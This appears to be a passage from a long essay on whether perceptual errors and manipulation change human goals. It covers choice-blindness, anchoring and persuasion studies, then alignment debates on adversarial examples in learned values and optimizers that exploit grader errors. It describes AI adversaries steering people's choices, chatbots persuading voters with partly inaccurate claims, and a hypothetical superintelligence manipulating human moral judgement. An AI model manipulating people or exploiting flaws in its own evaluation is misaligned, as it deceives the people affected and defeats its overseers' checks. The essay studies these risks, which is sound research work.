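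DF understood the task and carried it out, so she could still pursue a goal that someone gave her. None of these studies was designed to measure her preferences or values. The usual definition of agnosia doesn't mention them either. The version in *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, for example, requires adequate eyesight, language and general mental ability. Doctors would presumably notice if people with agnosia regularly became cruel or reckless, but that is the same kind of everyday knowledge that already supports step 2.

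Damage to the front of the brain can have the opposite effect. The best-known case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his skull. He lost sight in one eye but could still see with the other, talk, work and remember. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that a reliable, well-balanced man had become impatient, foul-mouthed and unable to stick to a plan. If Harlow was right, Gage's conduct, and perhaps what he cared about, changed while he could still see what was in front of him. But Harlow's account is short, and Gage later worked for years as a coach driver in Chile, which suggests he could still stick to a plan.

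A card-sorting test provides a more controlled example. Patients with frontal damage learned to sort cards by one rule, and then the rule changed. According to Payne and colleagues, the patients kept sorting by the old rule even while they correctly explained the new one. They could see the cards, and they knew the task. It is harder to tell whether their goals had changed, because their sorting suggests a change but their explanations don't. They may have wanted to follow the new rule but been unable to stop following the old one, which would make this a failure of performance.

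DF's case shows how much can go wrong when researchers draw conclusions from one patient. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports that, besides the damage to areas that recognise objects, she has thinning in a region further up that helps to guide movement. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, found that she reaches and grasps poorly when the target is off to one side, so even her spared ability is limited. In ordinary grasping she takes hold of objects well but is bad at choosing which part of a tool to hold in order to use it. Thomas Schenk also found that she could do some purely perceptual tasks, such as judging which of two dots was nearer to her finger, though she couldn't judge which was nearer to a cross. *Sharing the World* takes this to mean that she kept information about where things are relative to her own body, whatever she uses it for. After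 decades of tests, researchers still disagree about what exactly DF lost.

When a patient fails one task and passes another, the first task may simply have been harder. Neurologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. DF's counterparts are people with optic ataxia, who can describe what they see but can't reach for it properly, although Hesse and Schenk doubt that the two conditions are really opposites. For perception and goals, the pair would be someone with agnosia whose wants are unchanged and someone with frontal damage who sees well but wants different things than before. Both kinds of patient probably exist. To establish a double dissociation, researchers would have to give both groups the same tests of recognition and of what they want, and compare the results with what each person was like before the injury, which is rarely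 on record.

Such a pair would support step 3, which is only the claim that poor perception and sound goals can occur together. It would be weaker evidence about attacks, because a lesion damages whatever tissue it happens to affect, while an attacker searches for the input that does the most harm. Even if people with agnosia keep their wants for a lifetime, some pictures, words or arrangements of choices could still change what a healthy person wants.

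## Manipulations that reach choices and preferences

Psychologists can change what people choose through manipulations those people don't notice, and in some experiments the effect persists after the manipulation ends. This is the best evidence against step 2, the claim that people still want the same things when they are fooled. But choices depend on beliefs as well as values, so a changed choice is evidence against step 2 only if the person's values changed.

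### Steering people with a model of how they choose

The closest thing to an adversarial attack on human decisions is in Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They could not compute a gradient through a person, so they trained a small recurrent network to stand in for one. This kind of network keeps a running memory of what has happened so far, and theirs learned to predict people's next choices from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the adversary, over many simulated games against the stand-in. The adversary was rewarded whenever the stand-in did what the researchers wanted. Training it on real people would have taken far too long, so it played against people, recruited online, only after the simulated games.

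In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, winning either a cent or nothing each time. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it could not favor one by giving it more rewards. People who responded only to the number of rewards should have picked the two squares equally often. The 157 participants picked the adversary's target square 70% of the time.

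The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It rewarded the target square until the player had settled on it, then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. If the player switched, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, and for them the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

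These tactics were specific to people and transferred poorly to and from a simple learning algorithm. In simulations, the adversary trained on human choices got the algorithm to pick the target only 55% of the time, and an adversary trained on the algorithm got the stand-in for people to pick it 58% of the time. Attacks transfer better between image classifiers.

One of the other two games tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about the person playing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors. The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order.

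The last was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and may pass any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee may send back any part of the total. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. A version trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and sent back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a second version, which was trained to make both players' earnings equal. The second version narrowed the gap in earnings. For example, if someone invested 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left each side with about 20. Dezfouli and colleagues included this version to show that the same method can be used for good purposes.

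Nothing suggests that the participants stopped wanting the money. A smiley face worth a cent can steer only someone who wants the cent, so the adversary needed that goal to stay the same. It changed what people believed about which square was paying or how far they could trust their partner. In the game with the shapes, it probably didn't even change a belief, because the players knew the rule and failed to follow it in time. The proper test would have been to tell the participants how the rewards had been placed and then let them play on. Nobody did this, but they probably would have stopped preferring the target square.

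These results don't refute step 2, but they make it less comforting, because the people in the trust game had sound goals throughout and still lost money to a program that had learned when to exploit them.

### People who defend a choice they never made

A group at Lund University has used methods from stage magic to come closer to changing what people want. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the other face instead.

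People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) when they happened. Including people who later said something had seemed wrong raised the figure to at most 26%. Even with unlimited time to choose and faces that looked quite different, people noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. Many gave reasons for the choice they had not made, and some of those reasons could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

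Choice blindness occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers before a second taste or smell. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Because choices about jam are trivial, the group next tested moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked how far they agreed with 12 statements, for example that the government should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime. When people turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements came off, exposing statements with the opposite meaning next to the ratings they had already given. The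 experimenter then asked people to read some answers aloud and explain them.

People corrected 47% of the reversed answers, usually saying that they must have misread the question, but 69% of people failed to correct at least one of their two reversals. The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice the reversal, although they still missed almost a third of the reversals when their original answer had been at the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

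Chatbot developers train their models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 people to make such choices and then swapped some of them. The participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps.

The low detection rates probably exaggerate how blind people are, because someone can notice a swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* measured participants' pupils and found signs that many had detected the false outcome but said nothing. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Someone who trusts the experimenter may assume the mistake is their own, or may be too polite to mention it.

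Someone who is completely taken in may have a false belief about what they picked without having changed their preference. *Self-delivered misinformation* found this kind of effect on memory. After people had missed a reversal of one of their statements, 68% of their answers in a later memory test had moved towards the false version. They gave a different answer for only 19% of unaltered statements. Whether choice blindness threatens step 2 depends on what people want afterwards.

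### Whether the preference follows the false choice

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 people, then asked them to choose from the same pairs again without any swaps. People picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the ordinary pairs but 56.6% of the pairs that had been swapped. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they kept their original choice 43.8% of the time, so more than half the time they chose the face they had first turned down.

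Weak preferences could explain part of that last figure, since someone who barely preferred one face would be more likely both to miss the swap and to change their mind. But weak preferences can't explain the drop from 93.3% to 56.6%, because that comparison includes the swaps people noticed and the pairs to swap were chosen at random. The rejected faces also got higher ratings at the end of the session, when people saw the faces one at a time.

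*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) checked how long the change lasts. Participants in Singapore rated each face on the day of the experiment, and 25 of them rated the faces again about 16 days later. The table gives the average gap between the ratings of the chosen and the rejected face, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

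| | Same day | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose, gave no reasons | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chose, then explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Chose, then explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, explaining a real choice strengthened people's preference, and explaining a false one weakened it. The effect lasted an hour or so, and two weeks later the three gaps were practically the same.

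Changes to political opinions lasted longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people on a Swedish campus rated policies on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint. People left about half of these changes uncorrected. When they rated the same policies on paper a few minutes later, 73% of the uncorrected answers were on the opposite side from their original view. After a week, 41% still were. For answers that had not been altered, the figures were 11% and 12%.

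Those percentages overstate the manipulation's effect, because the people who accepted a false answer had been less confident to begin with. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, since the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. By that measure, the manipulation moved opinions by about 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 points after a week.

Half of the participants had to explain each answer, while the others only confirmed it. When participants accepted a changed answer, explaining it added nearly 10 points to the immediate shift. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People seem to work out what they think partly from the arguments they make, so arguing for a position they never held can lead them to adopt it.

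It is hard to tell whether the people in these experiments changed a belief or a goal. One of the Swedish policies would have moved control of schools from local councils to the state. Someone who changes sides on that may still want good schools and have a new opinion about how to get them. The faces are a better test, because finding a face attractive is not a means to anything else. People who falsely believed they had chosen a particular face then had a real but brief change in how much they liked it.

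That is a counterexample to step 2 as a general claim. People's preferences changed because they failed to notice what was in front of them. Separating beliefs from values works less well here than in the mushroom case, because a person with a weak preference seems to infer it from evidence, including their own past choices. Nobody has yet run the test that worked in the mushroom case, which is to reveal the trick and then ask people to choose again. The researchers generally revealed it only after their last measurement.

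### Voters in Sweden and Argentina

In the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people which of two coalitions they would vote for and how certain they were, then had them rate 12 policies that divided the two sides (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 of the participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original, altering an average of 6.8 answers per person. These participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of them accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp.

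When the manipulated participants stated their voting intention again, it had moved 15.9 points towards the false score on a 100-point scale. In a control group that had discussed its real answers, it moved by 1.7 points. One in ten of the manipulated participants switched sides, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The paper's headline figure of 48% open to changing sides includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after.

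Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same thing in Buenos Aires before the 2015 presidential election, with three trained magicians as experimenters. The 56 participants detected only 40% of the altered answers they were asked about, but none of those who had a preferred candidate switched. If one in ten people switched, as in Sweden, the chance of seeing no switches among 50 people would be about half a percent, so the difference between the two countries is probably not due to chance. In an online version, 5% of manipulated participants changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

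The Argentine voters said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. In Sweden, about half of the people who didn't move cited their ideological identity or their past votes. Some people in both countries accepted that their answers favoured the other side and still wanted their own side to win. Wanting one's own side to win looks much more like a goal than an opinion on petrol tax does, and it was harder to change.

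None of these researchers tracked how people voted, either, so a change in voting intention may not have changed any votes. In the Swedish experiment, they explained the trick as soon as it was over. *Depolarizing American voters*, which gave Democrats and Republicans false feedback about their attitudes to the candidates, claims only that the feedback made them see themselves as more open "at least momentarily".

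### Prices from a random number

Economists had already found that some preferences have surprisingly little basis. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy at that price. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

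The students' numbers affected how much they would pay for everything, but not how they ranked similar items. Nearly all of them valued the keyboard more than a cheaper trackball. They knew which they preferred but had little idea what either was worth to them in dollars, so any available number could serve as a starting point.

Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors like these had very little influence on what people would pay for common goods. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another experiment from the 2003 paper, in which people named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. *Anchoring in Economics*, a 2021 meta-analysis, found a moderate effect across all such studies. Anchors probably change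 the prices people name, but usually by less than a factor of three.

A shift in the price someone will pay is a weak case against step 2. The student who offers $56 and the one who offers $16 both want a keyboard and want to keep their money. The anchor changes how much money they will give up for the keyboard. In decision theory, that tradeoff is part of a person's values, so strictly speaking the anchor does change those values. But in ordinary speech, few people would say that someone who overpaid for a keyboard had acquired new goals.

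### Cues that work better than the real thing

All these manipulations depend on people not noticing them, but biologists know of another kind that works in plain view. A herring gull chick gets food by pecking at a red spot on its parent's bill. In the late 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks a range of cardboard and wooden models to see what set off the pecking. A thin red rod with white bands near the tip drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Other birds will leave their own eggs and try to sit on a giant artificial one. Tinbergen called such objects supernormal stimuli.

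The usual explanation is that the chick's response grows with certain features, such as redness, contrast and a long thin shape. No real bill had these features to such a degree, so natural selection did not favour an upper limit on the response. The rod exceeds the natural range in the direction that strengthens the response. An attacker who uses a model's gradient to alter a picture does something similar, but the alteration is small, while the rod's exaggeration is obvious.

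Whether the chick has been fooled depends on its goal. If it wants food, it is mistaken about the rod, but if it only wants to peck at thin red things, the rod is what it wants. Pecking alone can't show which goal the chick has, although a chick that gave up on the rod after getting no food from it would be behaving as if it wanted food.

Writers such as the psychologist Deirdre Barrett have applied the idea to people, treating sweets, pornography and television as human versions of the red rod. Much of this is argument by analogy, and few controlled experiments bear on it. In one, a 2019 study by the nutrition researcher Kevin Hall and colleagues, 20 adults lived in a clinic and ate as much as they liked. They ate about 500 calories a day more during two weeks of ultra-processed food than during two weeks of minimally processed food, although the meals offered had the same calories, sugar,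 fat and fibre. But they rated the two diets as equally pleasant, which would be surprising if the processed food worked like an exaggerated cue. They also ate the processed food faster, which may better explain why they ate more of it.

A person who overeats in these conditions has not obviously changed their goals either. Many people who finish the packet regret it, which suggests that they aimed to eat sensibly all along but that another impulse was stronger.

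### Conversations with chatbots

Experiments on persuasion by language models are far larger than the ones with card tricks. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports on almost 77,000 people in Britain who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The version the researchers optimised most heavily for persuasion moved people's agreement by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of an ordinary persuasive conversation remained.

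Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The amount of information in the model's replies mattered most, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These findings are particularly relevant to goals because a person who changes position after hearing a string of claims, some of them false, has been misinformed about the world. Their beliefs have changed through the same kind of error as mistaking the painted mushroom for an edible one.

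Choosing a candidate is closer to a preference. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, describes experiments before three national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Opposing voters moved around 10 points in Canada and Poland, more than in the United States, where voters had heard about both candidates for years. Here too, the chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, though some of it was inaccurate.

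Both studies used models that are well over a year old, and newer ones may persuade better. They also measured the effects of single conversations, mostly about policies and politicians. Neither tested whether a chatbot can make people care less about things like their friends or telling the truth.

### The worry about targeted manipulation

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked on the experiments with omelettes and cats and on the earlier one with briefly shown pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) told an audience of safety researchers that targeted manipulation of people was one of the most frightening things about AI. An ordinary social media feed only rearranges existing posts, yet it can keep someone scrolling for two hours. A system that generated video, sound and text live for one particular brain, using a record of that person's online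 behaviour, might be impossible to resist. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli", since perturbations built for classifiers also sway people to some degree.

The omelette experiments only slightly support this warning, because the bias they found was faint and concerned what a picture looked like rather than what people wanted. The work of Dezfouli and colleagues is better evidence because it follows the steps the warning describes: recording how people behave, fitting a model to the records, and optimising against the model. It moved choices by 20 points using only smiley faces. One finding from the persuasion experiments counts against the warning, since tailoring the message to the person added little. But those models were given only a few facts about each person, and nobody has published a test using years of someone's browsing history.

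The feed is also an unclear example of changed goals, because it seems to have overridden a goal for a while without replacing it, as with the empty packet of sweets. Sohl-Dickstein described coming to after two hours and thinking, "what did I just do?" Someone whose goals had changed would be pleased with the evening and would not ask that. If this happened every evening for ten years, though, the difference between overriding a goal and replacing it would stop mattering much, and the person might also stop minding.

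### Which preferences move, and under how much pressure

The preferences that researchers have shifted with small tricks are mostly ones that people had just formed or had never needed before. Few people have a settled view of which of two strangers is more attractive or what a trackball is worth. Strandberg and colleagues found that people were most likely to correct an altered answer when their original answer had been both extreme and confident. Party loyalty held completely in Argentina and for most voters in Sweden.

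*Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence* reports a similar pattern for direct argument. Forty people read challenges to statements they believed. Their belief in non-political statements weakened by 1.28 points on average, and in political ones by only 0.31. About seven weeks later, the non-political beliefs were still 0.75 points weaker than at the start, and the political ones 0.20. The study measured beliefs, not goals, but the political beliefs are presumably tied to what people care about, and they weakened about a quarter as much as the others.

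Holding a view firmly does not fully protect it, since some people accepted reversed versions of moral answers they had given at the ends of the scale. Researchers have hardly tested the deepest commitments, such as those to one's children. A card trick probably couldn't weaken a parent's love for a child, but the evidence for that is everyday experience rather than experiments.

Most of the shifts also faded. The liking for swapped faces was gone two weeks later. The shift in policy opinions shrank by more than half in a week, and the chatbots' effect shrank by about 60% in a month. However, the experiments lasted only minutes, and ethics committees would not allow a controlled, year-long attempt to change someone's values. Outside the laboratory, people do come to want different things after long exposure to a cult, a war or an addictive drug. Quintin Pope also gives extreme pain and starvation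 as examples. So the experiments show that preferences are fairly stable under light, brief pressure, but this finding can't be extended to a persistent opponent who has a good model of the person.

Step 2 therefore needs a qualification. People who misjudge what they see usually keep their goals, but the mistake can shift weak preferences, and nobody knows how well strong ones would withstand a serious attack. Step 3 still holds, because the example of the carpenter and her two rails needs only one clear case to make its point. But the argument can no longer suggest that human goals are beyond an attacker's reach, since experiments have shifted them using sticky paper and a second deck of photographs.

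## Whether a sense of good and bad can be fooled like a sense of cat and dog

The mushroom example treats a person's values as fixed numbers, so the only unknown is which kind of mushroom it is. Most of what people care about is less simple. Someone who wants to be kind can know all the facts and still struggle to decide whether it is kind to tell a friend that her novel is dull. Recognising an act as kind is a lot like recognising an animal as a dog. People learn both categories from examples, can't fully define either, and apply them to cases that nobody has labelled.

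If values work this way, they could also have adversarial examples, which would be situations that an agent wrongly judges to be kind or fair. Step 2 of the argument, that people's goals stay the same when their perception fails, assumes that goals and perception are separate, but an error in a learned sense of good and bad would be a failure of both. Telling the agent the truth would not expose the error. Someone about to eat a painted mushroom puts it down on hearing that it is poisonous, but an agent with a mistaken sense of kindness may already know exactly what its plan will do and approve of it anyway.

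### One error in a million

A classifier can be right about almost every ordinary case and still be dangerous to rely on in a large search. Suppose an AI system thinks up plans at random, and a grader, which is a program that scores plans, gives every sound plan between 0 and 100. One plan in a million is disastrous, and the grader mistakenly gives it 101. The system carries out the plan with the highest score. If it considers n plans, the chance that it picks a disastrous one is

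1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

because a single disastrous plan among the n is enough to come top.

| Plans considered | Disastrous plans among them, on average | Chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. If it erred on only one plan in a billion, a search through a billion plans would still end in disaster 63% of the time. To bring that down to 1%, the grader would have to err on no more than about one plan in 100 billion.

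The example depends on the disastrous plans getting the top score. If the grader gave them 50, the system would almost never pick them. But choosing the highest-scoring plan favours plans the grader overrates, and this effect, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, grows with the number of plans. Random search is also a slow way to find the grader's errors. Someone who can compute the grader's gradient may need only a few dozen steps to find one.

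*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows the same thing in a very simple setting. They trained a network to tell which of two high-dimensional spheres a point was on. The spheres shared a centre and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random ones. But the boundary it had learned was a lopsided ellipsoid, and in most of its main directions it ran inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. So the network misclassified some points on the spheres, although random testing had not found any.

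This matters for the hopeful argument that machines could learn human values as completely as they have learned faces. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has pointed out that image generators produce convincing faces, nostrils included, although no programmer could list everything a face needs. Critics on AI forums reply that a generator draws typical faces, whereas a planner looks for the best outcome it can find. Searching for the picture that a face classifier scores highest tends to produce a nightmarish pattern. One defender of the analogy suggested that planners could work like generators, by sampling realistic plans and favouring the good ones. A critic answered that this keeps the planner close to what people have done before, which rules out many of the things they would want a very capable AI for.

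### From monkey cells to moral concepts

Guo and colleagues found that cells in a monkey's visual cortex were about as easy to mislead as units in robustified networks. Commenters in a LessWrong thread with the same title as the paper extended this to ethics. They argued that the cortex has much the same structure whether an area deals with vision, language, movement or planning, so a person's concept of "good" should be about as robust as their concept of "dog". Because a monkey's concept of "dog" is about as robust as a robustified network's, and people are closely related to monkeys, they concluded that a machine could develop a concept of "good" at least as robust as a person's.

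The thread contains two opposite conclusions about how hard value alignment is. One comment concludes that robust value alignment is so hard that "it doesn't even work on humans". Its example is a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that arranges someone's surroundings so that the "virtue detector" areas of their brain fire as strongly as possible. The surroundings would feel extremely virtuous to that person but not to anyone else. The other conclusion is that value alignment must be "actually kinda easy", since a machine could match people without being very robust.

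The premise of a uniform cortex is partly true. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit. Mriganka Sur's laboratory later rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as cells in visual cortex do. But cortical areas also differ. Motor cortex, for example, has almost no fourth layer, and cells at the front of the brain have many times more connections than cells in V1, an early visual area.

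Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, the inference would not follow, because robustness depends on training as well as structure. An ordinary network and one trained to be robust can have the same architecture, yet small perturbations mislead the ordinary one far more easily.

People also learn visual and moral concepts from very different training. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* estimates that if people saw in frames, like a film, they would take in about 9.5 billion of them in ten years. People also discover visual mistakes quickly, for example when they misjudge a step. They get fewer lessons in fairness, and the feedback is slow and often contradictory. This is a reason to expect moral concepts to be more fragile than visual ones.

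Some protection may also be specific to vision. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020) reports that the better a network's early layers predicted the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the better the network withstood tiny adversarial perturbations. The researchers then made networks more robust by using a fixed model of V1 as the first stage. It isn't obvious what would provide similar protection for a concept like "fair".

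However, the monkey saw each picture for only a tenth of a second, and one commenter in the LessWrong thread was willing to bet that it would get the pictures right with more time. Another thought that neural networks are more like a person's split-second judgement than their considered one. People seldom have to make moral judgements that quickly. They can discuss a moral question for weeks and change their minds, so the recordings are weak evidence about whether considered moral judgement can be fooled.

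The pessimistic conclusion also generalizes too quickly from a few cells to the whole person, since making a "virtue" cell fire need not make anyone approve of what they see. The commenter who drew this conclusion also wondered whether the weaknesses of 100 people would average out if an attacker had to satisfy the median person. Those weaknesses would average out only where they differ from person to person. Pictures designed against a single robustified network led most people to the same wrong animal, so people evidently share some weaknesses, which an attack on a group could target.

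The optimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that understanding a value means having it, but a con artist may understand honesty very well without being honest. It also doesn't account for how many plans a machine might search. People usually compare a handful of plans, and other people can often stop the bad ones. Even a machine with exactly the human concept of "good" would be in the bottom row of the table if it picked the best of a billion plans.

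### Whether training can remove the errors

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2018, in comments on a summary of Christiano's research plans. Yudkowsky thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the "weird squiggles" that training leaves behind. He also thought a capable system would find them without an attacker. Plans that achieve something difficult are unusual compared with random plans, so the system would keep producing inputs unlike the ones it trained on.

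Christiano was more hopeful. He guessed that classifying every perturbed picture correctly, rather than most of them, just takes a larger network and more data. If a system generates strange inputs, its developers can train it on those, and keep training it as the inputs change. Christiano also thought a system could be safe without matching human judgement exactly, as long as it avoided catastrophes. He defined these as failures that nobody could recover from even if they happened in a laboratory. The system could avoid them by leaving a wide margin, just as a driver who doesn't know exactly where a cliff edge is can stay 50 metres away from it.

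Another participant doubted that a system could keep such a margin while doing anything important. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is the whole task. A flaw in its understanding would also affect many small decisions in the same way, so the errors would not cancel out. Christiano was not especially confident either. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment is the kind of problem whose solutions keep working as AI systems grow, and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it isn't.

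In 2024 Davis thought newer evidence favoured Christiano. When an attacker perturbs handwritten digits to fool one of Madry's adversarially trained networks, the changes make sense to people. They may turn a 9 into a 4 or a 7 by removing part of its loop. The altered animals in Gaziv's experiment looked wrong to people as well as to the network. Davis also describes an experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on perturbed pictures with the attacker's labels, such as birds altered to register as bicycles and labelled "bicycle". The network then did well on ordinary photographs. So the patterns that fool networks carry real information about what is in a photograph, even if people don't notice it. Davis tentatively concluded that better and perhaps more expensive training might remove the squiggles.

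The later test by Reznik and colleagues counts against this, because the robustified networks they studied still had squiggles after training. Yudkowsky also predicted, more narrowly, that nobody would have a competitive training method without squiggles by the time people were trying to build AI with general human abilities. Several companies are now trying to build such AI, and no such method exists, despite what Carlini calls "hundreds and thousands of papers" on defences. Christiano's prediction is harder to test because it concerned networks with enough size and data, and nobody knows how much is enough.

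Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied to Davis that adversarial training would be hard to apply to values even if it worked for pictures. The method needs a limit on what the attacker may do, such as changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps, and a superintelligence choosing among possible futures has no comparable limit. It also needs correct labels. Researchers can assume that a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, but one changed word can turn a fair contract into a swindle. Developers would have to ask people about each strange case, which would be slow, and the answers could be wrong if human values have adversarial examples too.

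### Whether values can be wrong about themselves

Dai had already raised this possibility in 2018. Evolution built the human mind with little foresight, partly from modules that resemble machine-learning systems, so Dai saw no reason to expect it to be free of their safety problems. Dai had thought of human values as something like a program with bugs in rare cases, but came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations and often badly outside it.

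Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. Shah expected people's quick moral judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar worlds, but argued that people can also reason explicitly and recognise when a situation is beyond them. Reasoning has served people well in places very different from those where humans evolved, whereas classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but doubted that this would stop a powerful optimiser. People can find a wrong argument extremely persuasive, and they often reason their way to what they already want to believe. Dai suggested that human persuaders alone had overcome both checks in cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism. The choice blindness experiments are a mild example, since people who explained a choice they had never made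 moved further towards it.

One reader objected that it makes no sense to call values mistaken. A classifier is wrong when its output disagrees with people's judgments or with the facts, but a person's values are themselves the standard, so there is nothing to check them against. If someone's values favour a bizarre future, that future is good by those values. Values can conflict or change, but those are different problems from being mistaken.

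Dai answered that people's values may be close to random when applied to very alien situations, and that it seems wrong to treat random results as someone's real values. A preference learned in childhood seems more truly someone's own than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain. The reader replied that all basic values are arbitrary because no further reason supports them, and expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations. Dai then suggested that values apply to people's mental models of a situation, and that these models may break down when the situation is too strange. But that makes part of the problem one of belief. Dai's example was ineffective charities, which may succeed by misleading the part of the brain that judges how much good a donation does. A donor who stops giving after learning that a charity achieves nothing was wrong about a fact, like the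 person who ate the painted mushroom.

A sense of good and bad can probably be fooled, in that people can make value judgements that are mistaken by their own standards. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and asked people to choose between a response with a certain result and a gamble. One group read that the certain option would save 200 people, and 72% chose it. A second group read that 400 people would die under the same option, and only 22% chose it. Many people would evidently have answered differently if they had read the other version. If they also think the wording shouldn't matter, at least one of those answers is mistaken by their own standards, even though they weren't missing any fact about the disease. More generally, a value judgement is mistaken in this sense if the person would withdraw it on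 seeing what had produced it. The same test applies to people's judgement, at a glance, that the spider was a snake.

This answer does not cover manipulation so thorough that its victim approves of it on reflection, as a convert may approve of having been converted. To call that person mistaken, we have to appeal to their earlier values, or to a theory on which values can be wrong however firmly someone holds them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that, on a wide range of ethical theories, solving the alignment problem requires dealing with arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that make them unreliable.

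The objection is weaker for an AI system, because its developers can compare its values with what they intended. Suppose its learned sense of "good" leads it to favor a future that would horrify them. They could say that it has misjudged the future or that it has the wrong goal, and both would mean the same thing. This is a serious problem for the argument from illusions. The carpenter's eyesight is separate from her wish for equal rails, so her visual error is no evidence about what she wants. But if an AI system pursues whatever its learned classifier marks as good, the classifier's weaknesses are weaknesses in the system's goals.

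### Wanting diamonds or wanting a high score

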